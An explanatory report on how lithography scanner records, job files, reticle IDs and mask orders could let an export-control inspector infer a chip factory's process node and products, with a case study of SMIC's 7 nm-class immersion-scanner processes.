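# What lithography scanner records reveal about a chip's process node and product type

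## How scanners print chips and what an inspector would ask

Photolithography uses light to transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In volume production, a scanner does this by projecting the image of a mask, or reticle, onto the wafer one rectangle at a time. A modern chip needs dozens of these printings stacked on top of each other. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the scanners for advanced chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts ASML's share at 90 percent of the most capable conventional machines and 100 percent of the newest type.

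A scanner works from stored instructions and measures each wafer before printing on it, so a factory accumulates detailed records of light energy, lens settings, the layout of the printed rectangles and the codes of the reticles. These records could interest governments because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, largely to limit who can make AI accelerators, the processors that do the matrix arithmetic of AI training and use. The question here is whether an inspector who had a factory's scanner records but no chip designs could tell how advanced the wafers were and what kind of chip they carried, assuming the records were genuine and complete.

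### One wafer through the cycle

A standard wafer is a silicon disc 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists the stages of production as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. Only lithography happens inside the scanner, so the scanner's records cover a small part of what the factory does to the wafer.

For each layer, a coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the wafer. The wafer then enters the scanner, which measures the position of the patterns already there, a step called alignment. ASML's machines have two wafer tables and, according to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*, measure one wafer while exposing another.

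The scanner then exposes the resist. Light passes through the reticle (or, in the newest machines, reflects off it), and the optics shrink the pattern, usually fourfold. The wafer moves a little and the scanner prints the next copy. It prints almost 100 copies per wafer and processes up to 275 wafers an hour. Each copy fills one exposure field, which measures at most 26 by 33 mm on standard scanners. A field may hold a single large die (one chip, before cutting) or many small ones.

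The settings for an exposure make up its recipe, and a job file holds the recipes for all of a product's layers. The recipe sets the dose, which is the light energy per unit of area, and the focus. Both have to stay within a narrow range or the printed lines come out at the wrong width. It also sets the numerical aperture and illumination, which govern how fine a pattern the scanner can print.

After exposure, a developer washes away the softened resist and an etching machine carves the uncovered silicon with charged chlorine or bromine gas, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). Later steps fill some of the etched shapes with metal. Then the factory coats the wafer again and starts on the next layer.

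After exposure and before etching, a separate tool measures overlay, the position error that remains between the new pattern and the old one. The pseudonymous lithographer Lithos Graphien stresses in *Litho World & Commerce* that the scanner does the alignment but does not measure the result. If the overlay is bad, the factory strips the resist, coats the wafer again and repeats the exposure with corrections, which lithographers call rework. So an inspector would find alignment data in a scanner's own log but not necessarily overlay data, and might find two exposures of one layer when only one remains in the finished chip.

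### How fine a pattern the light can print

The limit comes from diffraction. Light that meets a row of equal lines splits into beams, which spread further apart as the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, gets smaller. The lens must catch at least two beams to form an image. *Optical Lithography*, a field guide from the optics society SPIE, derives the limit for light that arrives straight on. For a pitch p, the beams sit at spatial frequencies that are multiples of 1/p. The lens accepts frequencies up to NA/λ, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles the lens takes in. The smallest printable pitch puts the first side beams at the edge of the lens, so 1/p = NA/λ. Half of that pitch, the width of one line, is 0.5 × λ/NA.

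Scanners do better than this by lighting the reticle at an angle. The central beam then enters near one edge of the lens and a side beam near the opposite edge, which lets the two stand twice as far apart and brings the half-pitch down to 0.25 × λ/NA. The general formula leaves the number open:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The factor k1 accounts for the illumination, the resist and the rest of the process. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

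Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners, which use 193 nm light and a layer of water between lens and wafer, have been the main tool of advanced chipmaking for the past two decades. Their best lenses reach an NA of 1.35. Graphien gives 0.27 as the lowest usable k1, which makes the smallest half-pitch 0.27 × 193 / 1.35 = 38.6 nm, usually quoted in the industry as 38 nm. Chipmakers leave some margin, and ITRS (2015), an industry-wide roadmap, put the practical limit at about 40 nm for plain lines and spaces. Complicated shapes fail at larger sizes. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners have smaller apertures but use 13.5 nm light, so they print much finer patterns, with a half-pitch of about 13 nm at an NA of 0.33 and 8 nm at 0.55.

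This formula is easy to misuse because k1 is partly a choice. According to Graphien, the US export rules of October 2022 restricted scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or finer but set k1 at 0.35, which gave an immersion scanner a resolution of 50 nm and left it outside the rule. The following year's version set k1 at 0.25, which gave the same scanner a resolution of about 36 nm. On Graphien's reading, that version would restrict every immersion scanner ever sold.

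A lithographer knows the pitch from the design and calculates k1 from it. An inspector without the design has to estimate the pitch from the wavelength and the NA, and the formula gives only a minimum. A single exposure on an immersion scanner cannot produce lines with a half-pitch below about 36 nm, but the same scanner can easily print lines three times as wide. A high NA in the records therefore does not prove that the pattern was fine.

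The illumination setting helps somewhat to narrow down the pattern's pitch. The illumination pupil is the distribution of angles from which light strikes the reticle, and engineers shape it to suit the pattern. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an array of 4,000 small mirrors that can form any pupil shape. For dense parallel lines, the best shape is a pair of bright spots placed so that the two beams enter the lens symmetrically. The spots then sit at σ = λ / (2 × p × NA), where σ (sigma) is the distance from the centre of the pupil as a fraction of the lens's full aperture. At an NA of 1.35, σ is about 0.89 for a pitch of 80 nm and about 0.60 for 120 nm. Two tight spots at 0.89 would therefore be decent evidence of lines at a pitch near 80 nm. Many layers mix several pitches, though, and it is harder to infer those pitches because the pupil is a compromise between them.

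### What a node name refers to

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing generations into process nodes with names like "7 nm" or "N2", but the number in the name no longer gives the size of a feature an inspector could measure. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, traces how the names lost that meaning. Until the mid-1990s, the length of a transistor's gate and the half-pitch of the metal wiring were about the same, and the node was named after that length. Then gates shrank faster than wiring. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011, Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch, and no important feature on the chip measured 22 nm.

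Gargini's *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) uses the 1994 definition of a node, the half-pitch of the tightest layer. By that definition, the most advanced chips of 2023 belonged to a 12 nm node, while companies were talking about 3 nm and 2 nm. *More Moore* (2020), from IRDS, the roadmap that succeeded ITRS, noted that foundries also had no consensus on how to name nodes.

Nodes do differ in real dimensions, mainly the pitch of the gates and the pitch of the finest metal wires. But an inspector who managed to recover only the gate pitch could not always identify the node. The IRDS roadmap that Moore cites projected a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm for 5 nm chips. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that the 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre, gives the 2 nm generation the same 48 nm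 gate pitch but a metal pitch of 22 nm.

Intel's 22 nm node is a useful landmark here, because its 40 nm half-pitch sits right at the practical limit of a single immersion exposure. Anything finer requires either EUV or multi-patterning, which means building one layer from several exposures, or from one exposure followed by extra deposition and etching. Both leave traces in scanner records. EUV is a different machine. Repeated exposures raise the count: Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that without EUV the dozen or so most critical layers need doubling or quadrupling. (The variant with extra deposition and etching is harder to spot, since most of the added work happens in other machines.)

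Overlay requirements tighten at the same time. When two exposures interleave to form one set of lines, a position error between them changes the spacing of the lines. Graphien lists three ways factories respond. They can send a wafer back to the same scanner for critical layers, which roughly halves the error compared with using any machine from a matched set. They can also take more alignment measurements or do more rework. All three take up scanner time, so factories use them sparingly. Even without overlay readings, an inspector might notice that certain layers always returned to one machine or got far more alignment measurements than the rest, which would be evidence that the process needed tight overlay on those layers.

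The scanner model is limited evidence of a chip's process node. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes an immersion scanner with 38 nm resolution that chipmakers use at both advanced and mature nodes.

### Which node, and which product

An inspector would ask which process node a wafer belongs to and which product it carries. Scanner records provide very different evidence for the two questions.

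A process node is a way of manufacturing chips. Its pitches, layer count and overlay requirements constrain what the scanner has to do, and the scanner's records describe what it did. The records are therefore physically connected to the node, though inferring the node from them may be imprecise.

A product is a particular circuit, and the pattern for that circuit is on the reticle. The recipe describes the dose, angles and focus of the light that went through the reticle, so an inspector could learn a good deal from it about how the chip was printed but very little about the circuit. Two processors made on the same process follow the same design rules and go through much the same layers, so their recipes may be nearly identical. Their reticle IDs will differ, but a reticle ID is a code for finding the right mask and does not describe the pattern on it.

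Scanner records give some indirect information about the product, because broad families of chips use lithography differently. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) reports that high-performance logic now has the smallest dimensions, DRAM (a computer's main working memory) trails it, and flash storage gains capacity by stacking layers with relatively large features. An inspector might therefore separate memory from logic using the same evidence that bears on the node. Telling one logic chip from another is much harder. The layout of the exposure fields can limit the size of the die, and a die that nearly fills a field is unlikely to be a phone processor, but it could be an AI accelerator or a large server processor.

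### Three strengths of finding

How much this matters depends on what the inspector has to establish. Fedasiuk and Torres complain that export controls on lithography tools depend on the production node or end use a buyer declares, and they want regulators to look at what a tool can do instead. A wafer inspector would face a similar gap between what a factory declares and what its scanners did. The inspector could report three kinds of result.

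The weakest conclusion an inspector could draw is that the records are consistent with the factory's declaration. For example, a factory says that a batch is 28 nm logic, and nothing in the records conflicts with that. This is some evidence for the declaration, but the same records may fit a neighbouring node just as well, and they will almost certainly fit many different products.

A finding that the records are inconsistent with the declaration is stronger, and the inspector can reach it without knowing what the wafers are. If several layers of the supposed 28 nm batch were each exposed through three or four different reticles, something is wrong with the declaration. The inspector needs the reticle IDs to make this argument, because two exposures of a layer through the same reticle may just be rework, while different reticles point to multi-patterning.

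An inspector can use the resolution formula to disprove a claim that one immersion exposure produced a 20 nm half-pitch. But inspectors will usually worry about an advanced wafer falsely declared as an old one. Optics can't rule that declaration out, because a factory could make an old design in a needlessly expensive way. The case against it rests on cost, and it can be strong because few factories would use many extra scanner hours for no benefit. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that making 7 nm-class chips without EUV takes one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, needs with EUV.

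Identifying a chip's node and product is hardest without a declaration, because the inspector has no claim to test and has to rule out every plausible alternative. Identifying the node requires reference records from known processes, and the result would probably be a class, such as "about 7 nm", rather than a manufacturer's trade name. Identifying the product requires evidence from outside the scanner, such as a mask order or a customer's design file, that links a reticle ID to a particular chip.

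## What an ASML job file and the factory database behind it record

Chipmakers keep their job files private, but universities that run older ASML machines publish instructions for writing them. *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020) is a manual from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), and UCSB Nanofab's *ASML System Programming* covers a similar machine at the University of California, Santa Barbara. UCSB Nanofab also publishes *ASML_JobCreator*, a script that writes job files as text, with a worked example. Together, these sources cover nearly every setting a user enters before one of these machines prints a wafer.

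Both machines are steppers, which expose a whole field at once, whereas a scanner sweeps a strip of light across it. They are much less advanced than the equipment in a modern factory. According to RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022), the Rochester machine uses 365 nm light and resolves features down to 350 nm, about nine times the size of the smallest features an immersion scanner can resolve.

### A job file, field by field

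A job has two parts. The wafer layout divides the wafer into a grid and places patterns on it, and the layer layout gives the exposure settings for each layer. RIT's machine allows up to 30 layers in a job, so one file can describe every exposure of a simple product.

The user first enters a job name, which must be new and contain no spaces, and can add a comment. The user then enters the cell size and the number of dies per cell. A cell is one step of the wafer, so its size is the distance from one exposure to the next, including the streets where a saw will later cut the dies apart.

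An image is a rectangle of pattern on a reticle. The user gives each image a name, a reticle ID and a size, and the machine moves blades over the reticle to cover everything outside the rectangle. The user can shift the opening between the blades away from the reticle's centre, which lets one reticle hold the patterns for several layers. RIT's *Mask Order Guide* describes reticles that carry three or four layers each to save money on masks.

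The machine also needs alignment marks. It usually prints them first, from a special reticle, and the laboratory etches them into the wafer as a "zero layer". The job gives the position of each mark (RIT requires at least two and allows up to 25) and specifies which marks the machine uses for each later layer.

In the layer half of the job, the user gives each layer an ID and chooses the images to expose on it. Each image gets an energy (the dose), a focus, an illumination mode, an NA and a sigma. The mode on these machines is either conventional, which lights the middle of the illumination pupil, or annular, which lights a ring.

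The table below shows the example in UCSB Nanofab's script. The script supplies defaults for many settings, so the example leaves some of them out.

| Field | Value in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Job name | TestJob_NoAlign (the file name) | Nothing on the wafer |
| Comment | Demo Job | Nothing on the wafer |
| Cell size | 4.00 × 4.00 mm | Step from one exposure to the next |
| Dies per cell | Default | Which partial cells at the wafer's edge get exposed |
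| Image ID | UCSB_Res | Nothing on the wafer |
| Reticle ID | UCSB-OPC1 | Which reticle the machine loads |
| Image size | 3.00 × 3.00 mm | Opening between the blades |
| Layer ID | Metal | Nothing on the wafer |
| Energy | 21 mJ/cm² | Dose |
| Focus | −0.10 | Height of the wafer relative to the image |
| Illumination mode, NA, sigma | Default | Angles of the light |
| Alignment marks | None | Where the machine looks for earlier patterns |

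The layer is named "Metal", but the images on it are a resolution test pattern and an alignment mark. The machine would print them the same way if the layer had any other name.

### What carries over to current scanners

ASML's *Reticle Design Manual* (2007) covers the older PAS 5500 family and TWINSCAN, the family that includes ASML's immersion scanners. Both families identify reticles by the same kind of barcode, use blades to expose part of a field, and rely on alignment marks. The manual also refers to jobs that contain reticle barcodes, so the reticle ID and the image window have clear counterparts on an immersion machine.

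The ASML patent application *Method of Applying a Pattern to a Substrate, Device Manufacturing Method* (Van der Sanden, Van Haren and colleagues, 2015) describes a scanner that receives recipe data as it loads each wafer. The data define the exposures and describe the patterns already on the wafer and those still to be made. The scanner measures the alignment marks and the height of the surface, adds these measurements to the recipe, and exposes the wafer. The operator can set the inner and outer sigma of the illumination.

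The two documents are evidence that TWINSCAN jobs still specify reticle IDs, image windows, alignment, focus and illumination, although neither is a manual for writing those jobs. The jobs must also specify a dose, because no scanner could work without one. It seems very likely, judging from the older machines, that current jobs also have names, comments and a count of dies per cell.

The two illumination fields, a mode name and one sigma value, have probably changed a lot. They can describe a disc of light but not a pupil shaped by thousands of small mirrors. An inspector would need the full pupil map to use the illumination as evidence of pitch.

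Alignment has also become more elaborate. In a patent application, Van der Sanden and colleagues describe a standard model with six parameters, which correct for shift, rotation and scaling of the grid of exposures. Advanced models have more than 15 or even 30 parameters and need many more measurements per wafer. The inventors expected that critical layers at 28 nm and below would ideally use an advanced model, so the choice of model in a recipe is weak evidence about the node. The measurements themselves may not survive, because in the practice the application aims to improve, the scanner discards each wafer's alignment data after exposure.

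### Labels, physical settings and optional fields

The factory can choose the job name, comment, image ID and layer ID freely, and renaming every layer in a job wouldn't change the chips. The names usually mean something to the engineers who use them, so if the records are genuine, a layer with the ID "M2" is probably the second metal layer. But an inspector can't count on readable names, because a factory may number its layers instead, and doing so isn't suspicious.

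Dose, focus, NA, illumination and cell size must be physically correct, because a wrong value ruins the wafer. The right dose depends on the resist. UCSB Nanofab recommends 18 mJ/cm² for one resist and tells users to find the best value by printing a test wafer with many combinations of dose and focus. The recorded dose therefore reflects the actual process, but it is hard to interpret because the same layer would need a different dose with another resist.

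The pattern only partly determines the NA, since a coarse pattern will print at many values. A higher NA leaves a smaller range of usable focus, according to UCSB Nanofab's guide, so a factory has some reason to lower the NA on its easy layers. A layer printed at the maximum NA therefore probably needed it more than a layer printed at a moderate one.

Cell size is probably the most dependable number in the file. If it is too small, neighbouring exposures overlap, and if it is too large, the factory wastes silicon on every wafer. Dozens of later exposures must also land on the same grid. The cell size is therefore useful for putting an upper limit on die size. The image size is less suitable because users adjust it to allow for imprecise blades. UCSB Nanofab's guide tells users to make the image slightly larger than the cell for mostly opaque masks and slightly smaller for mostly clear ones.

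The number of dies per cell would be even more useful for finding the die size, but it is optional. The machine uses it to decide which partial cells at the edge of the wafer contain at least one whole die and are worth exposing. The UCSB guide tells users to leave the number at one for small or oddly shaped pieces. A production factory has more reason to fill it in, because extra dies from the edge are worth money. However, RIT's machine also has a setting that exposes the whole surface, and a factory that used it could leave the count at one without losing any edge dies. So a value of 12 is good evidence that the field holds 12 dies, but a value of one could mean either that the field holds one large die or that nobody entered the real count.

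The job file is also only a plan for the exposure. When RIT's users start a batch, they can override the job's energy, focus, illumination mode, NA and sigma. They can also run test batches that vary the dose or focus across a wafer. An inspector should therefore rely on the machine's log of the exposure where it differs from the job file, and should exclude test batches before comparing doses.

### What a reticle ID proves

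ASML's manual specifies that a reticle's ID is a barcode of clear and opaque stripes, 5 mm tall, in the chromium layer outside the circuit pattern. The standard code has up to 12 characters. One option allows up to 24, and another puts up to 24 in a small square QR code. The reticle also has space for human-readable text. RIT's stepper reads the barcode as it takes the reticle out of its carrier.

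The customer chooses the characters in a reticle's ID, and the mask maker prints them. An ID such as UCSB-OPC1 identifies the reticle's owner, but a stranger could not tell from the ID 45024001A226 that RIT uses that reticle to print alignment marks.

The manual also describes a reticle data file, which stores information about a reticle under its ID, including its class, such as "production", and its mask type. ASML's format has codes for binary masks and two types of phase-shift mask. A binary mask either passes or blocks light. A phase-shift mask also delays the light in some areas so that waves cancel at the edges of features, which sharpens the image. The mask type is some evidence of how demanding a layer is, but very weak evidence of the product.

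The file can also hold measured properties, including the share of light that the reticle lets through, which the machine uses to correct for lens heating. This share depends on the pattern, so it might help an inspector recognise the kind of layer. A reticle for a layer of tiny holes, for example, would be almost entirely opaque. But the transmission is a single number for a pattern with billions of features, so a great many circuits would share it.

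If the same reticle ID appears in the log on two days, the natural conclusion is that the factory used the same mask twice. That is a valuable fact, because it connects wafers made months apart without any reference to what the mask shows. There are a few ways for the conclusion to fail:

- If a reticle has no barcode, RIT's users type in an ID by hand every time they load it, and they can make mistakes.
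- Older ASML software cuts a 24-character code down to 12, so two masks could look like one in the records of an older machine.
- If one reticle holds several layers, the inspector also needs the image shift to know which pattern the machine printed.

The opposite inference is weaker, because two different IDs do not prove that the patterns differed. Croke and Ridgway (2005), in *Rule based system and method for automatically generating photomask orders*, point out that a chipmaker with several kinds of exposure equipment may need more than one mask for the same layer. A busy factory might also want a spare. The copies would have different IDs but print the same circuit.

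### Where a factory keeps the product's name

*Host-Controlled Lithography*, by Cantal, Bangsoy and Alomia, explains how a Western Digital plant in the Philippines makes sure that the right reticle is used with the right wafers. The plant makes sliders, the small parts that hold a hard disk's read and write heads just above the disk. Sliders are not chips, but the plant patterns them with photoresist, ultraviolet light and masks. Each disk product needs its own slider surface and therefore its own masks.

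Under the old system, operators scanned paperwork and the reticle's case by hand and picked the recipe themselves. They could scan the wrong case, and they could carry on after a failed check. About once every two years, the plant exposed a batch through the wrong mask. The new system works in four steps:

1. A program collects the details of a batch from the plant's manufacturing execution system (MES), the database that tracks jobs through the factory. The details include the product type, the recipe and the reticle that is valid for that recipe.
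2. The operator loads a reticle. The exposure machine reads its ID and sends it to a host computer.
3. The host compares this ID with the valid one for the batch.
4. If they differ, the host puts the batch on hold and blocks the exposure, and the operator can't override it. If they match, the host sends the recipe to the machine and starts the exposure.

The plant had no wrong-mask exposures in the new system's first five months. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the old system had one error every two years and would probably have had none in five months either. For an inspector, the system's design matters more than its results. The exposure machine supplies the reticle ID and carries out the recipe. The product type comes from the MES, and the machine doesn't need it for either task.

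Chip factories seem to divide the work similarly. Slides from ASML on simulating its scanners place "wafer logistics and product control" in the MES, outside the TWINSCAN software. SEMI, the chip industry's standards association, also describes factory software that assigns batches to machines and manages the recipes. An inspector who copied only the scanner logs would probably get a list of reticle IDs without the table that connects them to products.

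That table would be better evidence than a job name. It has to pair each product with the correct reticle, because the wrong one would spoil the factory's wafers. But the product column might contain either the name on the finished chip's package or an internal code that means nothing outside the company.

### Joining the logs of several scanners

A wafer passes through more than one scanner. Van der Sanden and colleagues note that a factory may expose the demanding layers on an immersion machine and the rest on a dry one, or use EUV for some layers and DUV for others. Each machine's log covers only its own exposures, so to see the whole product, an inspector has to combine the logs, using the lot ID to match them. A lot is a batch of wafers that travels together, usually 25 in one carrier.

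Here is an invented extract from the combined logs of three scanners:

| Date | Scanner | Lot | Reticle ID | Layer ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Immersion A | L417 | 61K0482 | 20 |
| 3 March | Immersion A | L502 | 09T7731 | 20 |
| 9 March | Immersion B | L417 | 33B1906 | 24 |
| 11 March | Immersion B | L417 | 58D2240 | 24 |
| 19 March | Dry C | L417 | 72M0058 | 31 |
| 23 March | Immersion A | L388 | 61K0482 | 20 |

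The records for lot L417 show four exposures, in this order: 61K0482, 33B1906, 58D2240 and 72M0058. Layer 24 was exposed with two different reticles, which suggests multi-patterning. An inspector with only the log from Immersion A would see one exposure of L417 and could not tell that the process used multi-patterning.

The reticle IDs then connect one lot to another. L388 used the same reticle as L417 for layer 20, so the two lots probably carry the same product. L502 used a different one. It could be another product, but it could also be the same product printed from a spare mask, or a revised version of the chip with a few new masks. The inspector can check by following L502 through its later layers. If it shares none of L417's reticles, it is very likely a different product. If it shares all but one, a spare or a revision is more likely. (Reticles that print only alignment marks should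 not count, because unrelated products can share them.)

With complete logs, an inspector could sort a factory's whole output into groups of lots that use the same masks. The groups would show roughly how many products the factory makes, how many wafers of each, and how many exposures each one needs, but not what any of the products are.

An ordinary database can easily hold a large factory's exposure logs. SEMI gives figures for a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes about four months to finish each one. At 25 wafers to a lot, that is 4,000 new lots a month. If every lot needed 80 exposures, which is about right for a 7 nm process, the logs would gain around 320,000 entries a month. The length of time the logs must cover is a bigger constraint than their size, because they would have to go back about four months to include the first exposure of a wafer finished today.

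Lot IDs also have weaknesses. On RIT's stepper, the batch ID is whatever name the user types. A large factory has to be more consistent, or its own software could not track the wafers, but factories do split and merge lots. Following individual wafers is safer. *Individual wafer history storage for overlay corrections*, a patent on correcting alignment errors, proposes two ways to do this. The factory can read a code on the wafer itself, or it can combine the lot's code with the wafer's place in the carrier, as in "lot B0012—third substrate". The patented method is meant to store the errors that each machine, including etching and polishing machines, adds to a wafer. A factory that kept such histories would already have linked the records an inspector needs to join, and would have included steps that no scanner log contains.

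### What mask-shop records would add

The order for a mask is the most direct link between a reticle ID and a circuit, because it records the mask's barcode together with its pattern. In Croke and Ridgway's patent, which belongs to the mask maker Photronics, an order includes a mask set, the set includes masks, and each mask has one or more patterns. The data for a mask include its title, barcode, pattern files and critical dimensions, which are the sizes of the features that matter most.

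This hierarchy follows P10, a standard format for mask orders. According to SEMI, which publishes it, P10 also covers the measurements that the mask shop sends back with the finished mask. SEMI now lists the standard as inactive but still valid for use. Croke and Ridgway complain that many chipmakers found P10 too complicated and sent disorganised or incomplete orders instead, so the quality of old records may vary a lot. Even a small laboratory's order form can be useful, though. RIT's *Mask Order Request* (2020) has fields for the customer's name, company and project code, and for details of every layer.

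The critical dimensions would be the most useful addition for identifying the node, because they give the feature sizes that an inspector would otherwise have to estimate from the optics. However, the mask shop may record them at the larger scale of the mask. The list of masks in a set would also confirm the groups that the inspector had assembled from the scanner logs.

The pattern files would identify the product almost conclusively because they contain the design, but they are also what a chipmaker would be least willing to show. An inspector could more realistically ask for the mask order without the files and still get the title, the customer and the critical dimensions. However, the title is another label that can be chosen freely, and the customer's name may not help. In Croke and Ridgway's account, the mask shop's customer is the semiconductor manufacturer, so if a foundry orders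 masks for a chip that another company designed, the order may list the foundry as the customer.

The pattern files may not last as long as the masks. One mask maker promises on its *Order Support* page to archive a customer's original data for at least a year after the order, or longer on request. A factory can use a mask for much longer than a year, so an inspector who traced a barcode back to the mask shop might find the order but no pattern file.

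## SMIC's 7 nm-class chips made on immersion scanners

SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, has never had access to an EUV scanner because the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, but it was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights* explains that the company had to develop the process with only immersion equipment, which probably raised costs and produced more defective chips. SMIC has since added two improved versions, N+2 and N+3.

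Immersion scanners like the NXT:1980Fi also serve mature nodes such as 28 nm. Graphien argued in 2023 that an earlier 1980 model was good enough for 7 nm logic if used carefully. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, SMIC alone had more than a hundred DUV machines that it could shift between nodes, and Western governments did not know which nodes the machines served. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates that about 350 immersion scanners now operate in China.

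A list of a factory's scanners is therefore not enough to determine the process node. An inspector could probably tell from the scanners' records whether a process was 28 nm or 7 nm-class, but would have to look at the whole sequence of exposures, because the settings for any single exposure can be quite misleading.

### Working back from the illumination to the pitch

For a pattern of equal lines, the best sigma depends on the angle at which the lines scatter light. When light of wavelength λ arrives straight on at lines with pitch p, the first side beam leaves at an angle whose sine is λ/p. Tilting the incoming light tilts all the beams. *Proposal of Plane-Parallel Resonator Configuration for High-NA EUV Lithography* (2022) gives the usual rule for off-axis illumination, which is to tilt the light by half the total scattering angle. The central beam and one side beam then enter the lens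 symmetrically, so if the wafer sits slightly too high or too low, both beams pick up the same delay and the image stays sharp.

The sine of this tilt is λ/2p, and dividing by the NA gives sigma:

σ = λ / (2 × NA × p)

On an immersion scanner at full aperture, λ / (2 × NA) is 193 / 2.7, or 71.5 nm, so the formula becomes σ = 71.5 / p. A pitch of 90 nm, about the finest wiring in a typical 28 nm process, needs a sigma of 0.79.

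Sigma can't exceed 1, which sets the same limit on a single exposure as the resolution formula. The spots of light also need some width, so *Got a Litho Question?* (Mack, 2004) puts the practical limit of k1 for a dipole (a pupil with two spots) at about 0.28. On these scanners, that is a pitch of 80 nm.

An inspector would reverse the formula to calculate the pitch from sigma, as p = 71.5 / σ. If the spots stretch from a sigma of 0.80 to 0.95, the pitch could be anywhere from 75 to 89 nm. This is the easy case, because it assumes that the layer consists of equal parallel lines.

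Most layers don't have a single pitch. Semiconductor Digest reported an experiment in which imec printed 65 nm contact holes at a range of spacings on an immersion scanner with an NA of 1.2. The researchers tested pupils that mixed central and off-axis light, and could shift the balance by changing the sigma values and the relative brightness of the parts. A pupil of this kind doesn't correspond to a single pitch. Isolated lines make the pitch even harder to infer, because they benefit much less clearly from off-axis light than dense lines do.

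Engineers also disagree about what to optimise. According to another article in Semiconductor Digest, the best settings for depth of focus (the range of heights at which the image stays sharp) can differ from the best settings for exposure latitude (the tolerance for errors in dose). Two factories could therefore print the same pattern with different pupils because one prioritised focus and the other dose. Engineers could also choose the same pupil for two quite different patterns.

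A narrow dipole is much better evidence of a layer of parallel lines. Mack notes that it prints lines in only one direction, so an engineer has little reason to choose it for any other kind of layer.

### Lines finer than the scanner printed

An inspector who finds a narrow dipole with a sigma of 0.60 can correctly conclude that the scanner printed lines at a pitch of 120 nm, but the lines on the finished chip may have a pitch of 30 nm.

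Self-aligned double patterning lets the factory make two lines from each one the scanner prints. The scanner is used only in the first step, to print temporary lines called mandrels. A deposition machine coats the mandrels with a thin film, and an etching machine strips the film from the flat surfaces, leaving "spacers" on the mandrels' sides. The factory then removes the mandrels. Because each mandrel had two sides, twice as many lines remain, at half the pitch. Repeating the later steps on these lines gives quadruple patterning, at a quarter of the original pitch.

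Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, sliced open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, and measured it under an electron microscope. In the processor cores, the fins (the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors) were about 32 nm apart. That spacing would result if the scanner printed mandrels at a single 128 nm pitch, which was then divided by four, but the cores alone were also consistent with mandrels at two different pitches, 120 and 110 nm. Ahmad and Wagner settled on the single pitch only after adding the fin pattern from a block of memory cells.

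The table below applies the sigma formula to their measurements. M0 is the lowest layer of wiring, and the table lists the patterning methods that best fit the cross-sections.

| Layer on N+3 | Pitch on the chip | Likely method | Pitch the scanner printed | Best sigma at NA 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 128 nm | 0.56 |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | 130 nm | 0.55 |
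| M1 | 38 nm | Double patterning | 76 nm | 0.94 |
| M2 | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm | 0.89 |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 80–82 nm | 0.87–0.89 |
| M7 to M10 | 128 nm | Single exposure | 128 nm | 0.56 |

The fins and the wires in M7 to M10 need the same sigma, although the fins are four times as dense. M2 and M4 would also look alike. Layers from older processes can cause confusion too. SemiAnalysis gives 64 nm as the finest metal pitch of TSMC's 16 nm process, and if a factory splits those wires evenly between two exposures, each exposure prints them at a 128 nm pitch.

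The printed pitch can increase from one process to the next even as the final pitch shrinks. The older N+2 process had an M0 pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can reach from a printed pitch of 80 nm. On N+3, the M0 pitch fell to 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning and a printed pitch of 130 nm. An inspector who compared only the M0 illumination would probably mistake the newer process for the older one.

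Spacers also make the type of scanner weaker evidence of a chip's node. SemiAnalysis calculates that a dry 193 nm scanner with an NA of 0.93 could reach the 40 nm metal pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process through quadruple patterning, at a fairly comfortable k1 of 0.385. This would be less economical than immersion, but a log without immersion exposures still wouldn't strictly rule out a 7 nm-class chip.

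The order of the exposures resolves some of the ambiguity. Factories make fins before any wiring, so a uniform grid of lines near the start of a wafer's history is probably a fin layer, and one near the end is probably upper wiring. Most 28 nm processes use flat transistors, which have no fins. The inspector would still need records from the deposition and etching machines to confirm the final pitch.

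### Counting exposures and cut masks

Double and quadruple patterning with spacers save exposures when forming lines, but turning those lines into a circuit adds some back. The spacer film runs all the way around each mandrel, leaving long lines that join at the ends. The factory then has to cut the lines in some places and block the gaps between them in others, which requires separate reticles.

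*SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the blogger chentfred, analyzes a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024. A single metal layer with a pitch of 24 nm would take one core mask for the mandrels and up to four cut or block masks. SMIC proposes that some of these masks both trim the fine lines in one zone of the chip and print more widely spaced wires, at a pitch of 38 nm or more, in another zone through two rounds of exposure and etching. The patent application doesn't prove that SMIC runs this process, but the number of masks is realistic. A 2019 TSMC paper mentioned five DUV layers for the lowest metal of a 5 nm design, which a forum analysis on SemiWiki interprets as one exposure for the lines and four for the cuts.

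In a scanner log, such a layer would appear as five exposures of the same wafer through five different reticles. The first would probably have a narrow dipole. The others would have different pupils, because cuts are short and scattered. If the later exposures all align to marks from the first, the inspector could group them even if the factory had given each its own layer ID.

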